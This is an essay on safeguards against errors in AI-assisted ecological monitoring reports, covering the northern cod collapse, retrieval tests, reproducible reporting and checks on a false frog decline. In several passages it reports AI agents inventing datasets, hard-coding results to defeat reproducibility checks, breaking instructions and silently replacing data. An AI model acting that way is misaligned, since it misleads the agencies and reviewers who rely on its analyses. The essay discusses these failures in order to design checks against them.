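The 60% figure is an assumption, and so is treating all errors alike. Reviewers catch some kinds of error more reliably than others, and one wrong sign in a population trend can matter more than 20 wrong references. An agency could estimate its own figures by planting known errors in old reports, giving them to its reviewers, and recording which errors each reviewer missed. If two reviewers each missed 40% of the errors, and their misses were independent, we would expect both to have missed the same 16%. A much larger overlap would mean that the second review was adding little.

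### An error made by people

The collapse of the northern cod off Newfoundland shows how a modelling error can lead to a bad ecological decision even when AI is not involved. In the 1980s, Canadian government scientists estimated the size of the stock partly from the catch rates of commercial trawlers. Those rates stayed high, so the assessments were too optimistic, and the government set quotas that the stock could not support. The government closed the fishery in July 1992, which put tens of thousands of people out of work.

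Trawler crews go where the fish are rather than sampling the sea at random, and they get better at finding them, so they can fill their nets from the last dense shoals while the stock shrinks. *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) reports that using commercial catch rates can lead to gross overestimates of a stock and so contribute to overfishing. Good detection hid a real decline in the cod, a fault similar to the one in the frog example, where a drop in detection made a stable population appear to decline.

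Suppose managers set a quota that lets the fleet take 20% of a stock each year. If the assessment puts the stock at 1 million tonnes, the quota is 200,000 tonnes. If the stock is really 500,000 tonnes, the fleet would take 40% of it. The following year's assessment may repeat the error, because the fleet can still find fish.

The model was only one cause. Ministers sometimes allowed larger catches than their scientists advised, and researchers have argued about how much unusually cold water contributed. But there were warnings from sources that did not seek out the cod as the trawlers did. Inshore fishermen, who used fixed gear and waited for the cod to come to them, complained of poor catches. Research vessels, which trawled at sites chosen in advance, did not show the same growth as the commercial fleet's data.

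Those other observations eventually helped scientists work out what had gone wrong. They could compare the commercial catch rates with the research surveys, rerun the assessments without the misleading data, and change how they estimated the stock. If the original estimate had come from an agent that never ran an assessment, the collapse would still have shown that the number was wrong, but the scientists would have had no faulty assumption to find and correct.

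## Trials of safeguards

A safeguard that catches invented references may still miss an invented analysis. The table lists the main safeguards, the faults each can catch in a monitoring report, and how much testing each has had.

| Safeguard | Faults it can catch | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a vetted database | Invented source, real source misdescribed | Tested against human experts |
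| Detailed prompts and specifications | Missing step | Tested in repeated runs |
| Repeated runs | Missing step, if the runs differ | Proposed |
| Automated reference checks | Invented source | Tested on published papers |
| Reproducible reports | Analysis reported but not run | In use for ten years, no controlled trial |
| Monitors for satellite-image models | Conclusion stronger than its evidence, if the images have degraded | Tested in one small experiment |
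| Disclosure rules | None directly | In force, effect untested |
| Human checking | All five, given the records | Recommended, untested on monitoring reports |

### Retrieval from vetted evidence

Retrieval gives a model passages from a chosen collection so that it does not have to answer from memory. Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025), in *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, tested retrieval on the Conservation Evidence database, which summarises studies of whether conservation actions work. They used the pages for 2,250 actions that at least one study had tested.

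Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote four-option multiple-choice questions from these pages. Automatic filters removed flawed questions, such as those whose wording gave away the answer, and left 1,867. Two members of the database team then chose 45 clear questions with one correct answer each. Six of their colleagues answered the 45 using the database, and ten models from 2024 answered the same questions.

With the best retrieval method, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each answered 44 of the 45 questions correctly (97.8%), while the experts averaged 94.8%. Only the smallest Llama model, at 86.7%, did significantly worse than the experts. Each question is worth 2.2 percentage points, so the exam is too short to show that any model beat the experts. The experts took a median of 140 seconds per question, and the models answered almost instantly.

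The larger set of questions shows how much the retrieval method matters.

| Pages given to the model | Searches that found the right page | GPT-4o score | Llama 3.1 8B score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.8% | 62.6% |
| Two, from a keyword search | 61.8% | 83.2% | 73.9% |
| Two, from a search by meaning | 75.2% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Two, from both searches combined | 83.2% | 90.2% | 80.1% |
| The right page and an irrelevant one | – | 94.4% | 86.1% |
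| The right page only | – | 95.3% | 90.4% |

A keyword search can miss a page that uses "amphibian underpass" if the question contains "toad tunnel". A search by meaning converts each text into a point in a mathematical space and returns the pages closest to the question. The combined method takes the top five pages from each search, and a small model compares them with the question and keeps the best two.

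When the combined search missed the right page, GPT-4o probably answered from memory. If it scored 94.4% whenever it had that page, it must have scored about 69% the rest of the time, almost the same as with no pages at all. A reader could not have told the answers from memory apart from the others. The exam could not test whether a model would report that the database had no answer, because every question came from a page that had one.

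Iyer and colleagues describe their results as a plausible upper limit and expect more errors in free-text answers. They think using a model to direct people to the right database page is justifiable, but warn that general models used "out-of-the-box" are likely to misinform decision-makers. The models' scores without database pages support that warning, although the study did not test chatbots that search the web.

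Retrieval makes sources easier to check, because a reader can open the page behind each claim, but it does not validate a new field analysis. The database might contain ten sound studies showing that clearance harms a frog, but none of them would show whether the frog declined at these 100 sites this year. A model could describe all ten correctly and still cite them as support for a decline that never happened, and the genuine references might make the false trend more convincing.

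Gallois, Salili-James and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-tracking ecological interpretation using bespoke quantitative large language models*, connected OpenAI models to a table of eBird records and asked 100 questions about it. With no added instructions, the chatbot replied to 46% of the questions that the table did not contain the answer. The final version had a newer model, a description of every variable, worked examples and a calculation tool. The paper reports that this version answered 77% of the questions correctly and 36% incorrectly, and was unsure about 2%. These figures add up to 115%, so at least one is wrong.

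The final version correctly answered 82% of questions about bird communities and 67% of those about behaviour. It also answered "unsure" less often, which is an improvement only where the table contained the information needed to answer the question. Gallois and colleagues recommend that people lead the design and implementation of any inferential statistics, which would include estimating an occupancy trend.

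### Prompts, specifications and repeated runs

A more detailed prompt can stop a model from choosing the wrong method. Brown and Spillias compared four prompts asking for a statistical test for an ecological dataset, and ran each prompt ten times on several models. Count models suit fish abundance because fish are counted in whole numbers. No model suggested them in response to the shortest prompt, which asked how to test the relationship between two continuous variables. The most detailed prompt gave the variable types, sample size and study design, and every model suggested count models every time.

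The comparison is weaker evidence against the AI models than it seems, because the short prompt described the data wrongly. Fish abundance is a count, but a count model would have been a poor answer to the question as written. The result shows that AI models depend on the user to describe the data correctly, which takes some statistical knowledge.

In another test, models had to write code for a distance matrix, a table of the distances between every pair of items in a dataset. Every model got the right answer in 90–100% of runs with a detailed prompt, but most failed with a brief one. GPT-5 Codex was an exception, getting the right answer from the brief prompt in nine runs out of ten.

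A specification sheet, like those in Brown and colleagues' test, records the details that a good prompt needs. Brown and Spillias recommend attaching a file of these details to every request and choosing the method before an agent writes any code. They also suggest asking the model what other information it needs, then starting again with a fuller prompt. AI assistants usually start answering without asking the kind of questions that a human statistician tends to begin with.

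A specification prevents only the omissions its writer thinks of, and can miss others, such as the collinearity that Brown and colleagues' agents overlooked. Agents may also break explicit instructions. For the frog survey, specifying "the trend in annual totals" would reliably produce the false decline. To avoid this, the specification would have to require an occupancy estimate from the visit-by-visit records, with detection allowed to differ between years.

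Repeated runs can agree because they all make the same error. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of a random slip, and one task in ten contains a trap that catches every run. A single run is then wrong 28% of the time. If random slips never coincide, three runs will still agree on a wrong answer in 10% of tasks. More runs would not lower that figure, because those errors all come from the trap. The short prompt in Brown and Spillias's test had this effect, since none of its runs suggested a count model.

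A simulated survey can reveal errors that repeated runs miss. An agency could create records of a frog that occupies the same 60 ponds in two years but is harder to see in the second, then give them to the agent. If the agent reports a decline, the agency knows before the real survey that its instructions or its model are inadequate.

Brown and Spillias point out that the speed that makes selective reporting easy is also useful for testing how much a result depends on the method, provided the report includes every version of the analysis.

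### Checks on references, figures and images

Software can look up a report's references in minutes, and most of the references that Topaz and colleagues' software labelled as fabricated were in fact fabricated. But many of the sources cited in monitoring reports are not indexed. If 25 of a report's 60 references are to consultants' surveys, the software may flag all 25, and someone will have to request copies to check them.

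Reproducible reporting guards against results from an analysis that nobody ran. The report contains code that runs the analysis on the data and inserts the result, so the figure changes if the data change. In an ordinary report, the writer types in an estimate such as 0.39.

*Implementing reproducible fisheries research* (Middleton, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes ten years of using the Kahawai Reporting System, in which code defines every analysis in full and runs in a consistent computing environment so that others can reproduce the results. The team says the gains in openness, efficiency and collaboration have justified the extra work, which is greatest for people new to the software. The paper describes the experience of a team that chose the method, and it does not show how many errors the method prevents.

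An agent could still defeat the system by typing 0.39 directly into the code, or by writing code that invents a dataset, as some research agents have done. The agency should therefore rebuild the report from its own copy of the field data. Rebuilding the report will not correct a bad method. Code that compares 52 sites with 39 will produce a 25% decline every time, although an ecologist who reads the code can at least see that it does not account for detection.

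The final code also leaves out the analyses that the agent tried and dropped, so a reviewer needs the execution record too. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor caught far more of the faulty projects when it had that record.

Monitors for earth-observation agents check a model's output before it enters the analysis. Mousist tested one that measures the disagreement between a model's answers. It subtracts the normal level of disagreement on clean images, divides by the standard deviation and then subtracts 0.25. It adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes 14.54. If disagreement stayed one standard deviation above normal, the alarm would sound at the twentieth image.

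Besides the striped images described earlier, Mousist tested blurred ones. The monitor raised alarms for five of the six types of land cover. The average error had risen for four of those five, but for the fifth, ice and snow, it had fallen slightly, from 2.7 to 2.5 percentage points.

The monitor detects only growing disagreement, so it will miss a model that is consistently wrong from the start. The tested model's estimates of land were already wrong by an average of 18.3 points on clean images. The test covered one small model and 15 satellite scenes, too few to show how the monitor would perform in a national habitat survey.

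### Disclosure rules and guidance

Disclosure rules let readers see where a model was involved. *Harnessing large language models for coding, teaching and inclusion* (Cooper, Clark and colleagues, 2024) states that the editors of the journal *Methods in Ecology and Evolution* require a clear statement in the methods section if large language models helped to produce the work. The corresponding or senior author must take responsibility for any code or text that the model generated. Spell-checkers and similar aids are exempt.

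Flemyng (2025) sets out a more detailed rule for evidence syntheses, which combine the results of many studies. It is a joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all set standards for such work. Authors must declare when they use AI to make or suggest judgements, including to extract data or draft conclusions. They should name the tool, its version and the date, and explain why it suits the task and how they validated it. Where practical, they should also publish the prompts, outputs and code.

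Disclosure doesn't correct any of the five faults, and neither document reports a test of whether the rule reduces errors. Authors can disclose only what they know. If an agent replaced half the dataset without the author's knowledge, the author could truthfully write that an agent ran the analysis and still mislead the reader. A disclosure that identified the execution record and who checked it would give a reviewer more evidence to assess.

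The four organisations also require human oversight and support the Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations. According to slides from the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, RAISE's developers began with a survey that drew 164 responses and issued a first version in September 2024. They expanded it to three papers in 2025. This process can show broad support for the guidance, but it cannot show that reviews following it contain fewer mistakes.

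Cochrane Canada's *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* gives the current advice on language models as "proceed with mitigations". Reviewers must either check the output themselves or validate the tool within their own review. Cochrane is organising a study that evaluates selected tools in this way, and it issued further guidance in March 2026.

Monitoring agencies could adapt the idea of validating a tool within the review. Before relying on an AI agent for this year's survey, an agency could test it on an earlier survey that a statistician has already analysed. The agency could then delete the visit records from a copy of that survey's data and check whether the agent reports that they are missing.

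Guidance for ecologists is also mostly at the proposal stage. Andrews Forest's *Guidelines for GenAI Use in the Ecological Sciences*, a notice from a research forest in Oregon, introduces seven guidelines that treat AI as a support for human expertise, not a replacement. *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes documented model versions, audit access and performance thresholds that users agree on in advance.

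Ammar and colleagues use the British Bat Survey as their worked example. Volunteers put out sound recorders, software identifies the bats, and experts check the results, especially for rare and difficult species. The survey shows that a large programme can include expert checks, but Ammar and colleagues do not compare its error rate with and without those checks. The software is also a specialised sound classifier, which doesn't write analyses or explain trends.

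### Who does the checking

Some practitioners think hallucination calls more for good procedures than for alarm. Christos Mammides, an ecologist interviewed by The Wildlife Society, compares a model to a colleague who sometimes gives a wrong answer. You would keep asking that colleague questions, but you would check the answers and organize the work so that mistakes did not spread. Mammides suggests having a second model look for errors, because nobody can realistically check thousands of lines of code by hand.

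The comparison is useful because scientists already work this way with one another. Few people would accept a new analyst's population trend without seeing the data, and an agent's trend should be treated the same way. The comparison also directs attention to the procedure, which an agency can change, unlike the model's general reliability.

The main reply is that checking needs people who know what to look for. Cooper and colleagues call evaluating the output the hardest and most important part of using a model to write code. They add that errors are more common with less-used methods and software, where fewer people can spot them. Brown and Spillias warn that novices write poorer prompts and are less likely to recognise bad advice. Seascapemodels notes that experienced researchers may also check too little because they become overconfident.

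Time is the other constraint. Flemyng acknowledges that validating a tool takes time, effort and skill, and that authors must decide whether the gain is worth it. Suppose an agency's only statistician has 20 hours a week for checking, and each proper check takes four hours. The agency can check all the work of human analysts who produce five analyses a week, but only a fifth of the work of agents that produce 25. Agents therefore differ from fallible colleagues in that they can produce errors faster than the agency can check for them.

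A second model can reduce the statistician's workload but may miss the same errors as the first, so it is safer to use it to rank analyses for review than to approve them. The statistician should first review analyses that could change a permit or a quota, then a random sample of the rest. Software can handle checks that need no judgement, such as rebuilding the report or confirming that every site has a visit log. Mammides is right that a procedure will catch more than general vigilance, but only if the agency pays for the expert hours it requires.

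### Checking the 25% decline

Most of these safeguards would miss the false decline in the opening example, in which surveyors saw a species at 52 sites and then at 39. The references could be real, the code could reproduce the figure, and ten runs could all produce the same one. A reviewer has to request the records behind each step to find the fault.

| Step | Record to request | Question it answers |
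|---|---|---|
| Survey design | List of sites, with the date and reason for choosing each | Are these the same 100 sites, and do they represent the area? |
| Observation | Log of every visit, including those with no sighting | Did surveyors search equally hard, in the same season and weather? |
| Identification | Photographs or recordings, with the results of a second check | How many sightings were of another species? |
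| Estimation | Visit-by-visit sightings, code and execution record | Did occupancy fall, or only detection? |
| Attribution | Habitat measurements at the same sites in both years | Did the species decline more where habitat shrank? |
| Recommendation | The decision rule and the result that triggered it | Would the advice change if occupancy were stable? |

The reviewer can settle the main question with the estimation records, and can get a first answer with a pocket calculator. With three visits per site and the same chance of a sighting on every visit, the number of sites with two sightings divided by the number with one estimates *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of seeing the species on one visit to an occupied site. In the first year, both expected numbers are 22.5, so the ratio is 1 and *p* is 0.5. In the second year, the expected numbers are 11.3 sites with two sightings and 26.5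 with one, so the ratio is 0.43 and *p* is 0.3.

At those rates, three visits should detect the species at 87.5% of occupied sites in the first year and 65.7% in the second. Dividing the number of sites with a sighting by these shares gives 60 occupied sites in both years. Real counts would fit less neatly, so the reviewer should still ask for the full occupancy model and its uncertainty.

If nobody measured habitat at these sites, the reviewer should also delete "habitat loss" and the advice to restrict clearance. Restricting clearance may still be wise, but the recommendation would need other evidence.

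If the team kept no log of individual visits, it can report only that surveyors saw the species at 52 sites in the first year and 39 in the second, and that the data are not enough to tell whether its occupancy changed.
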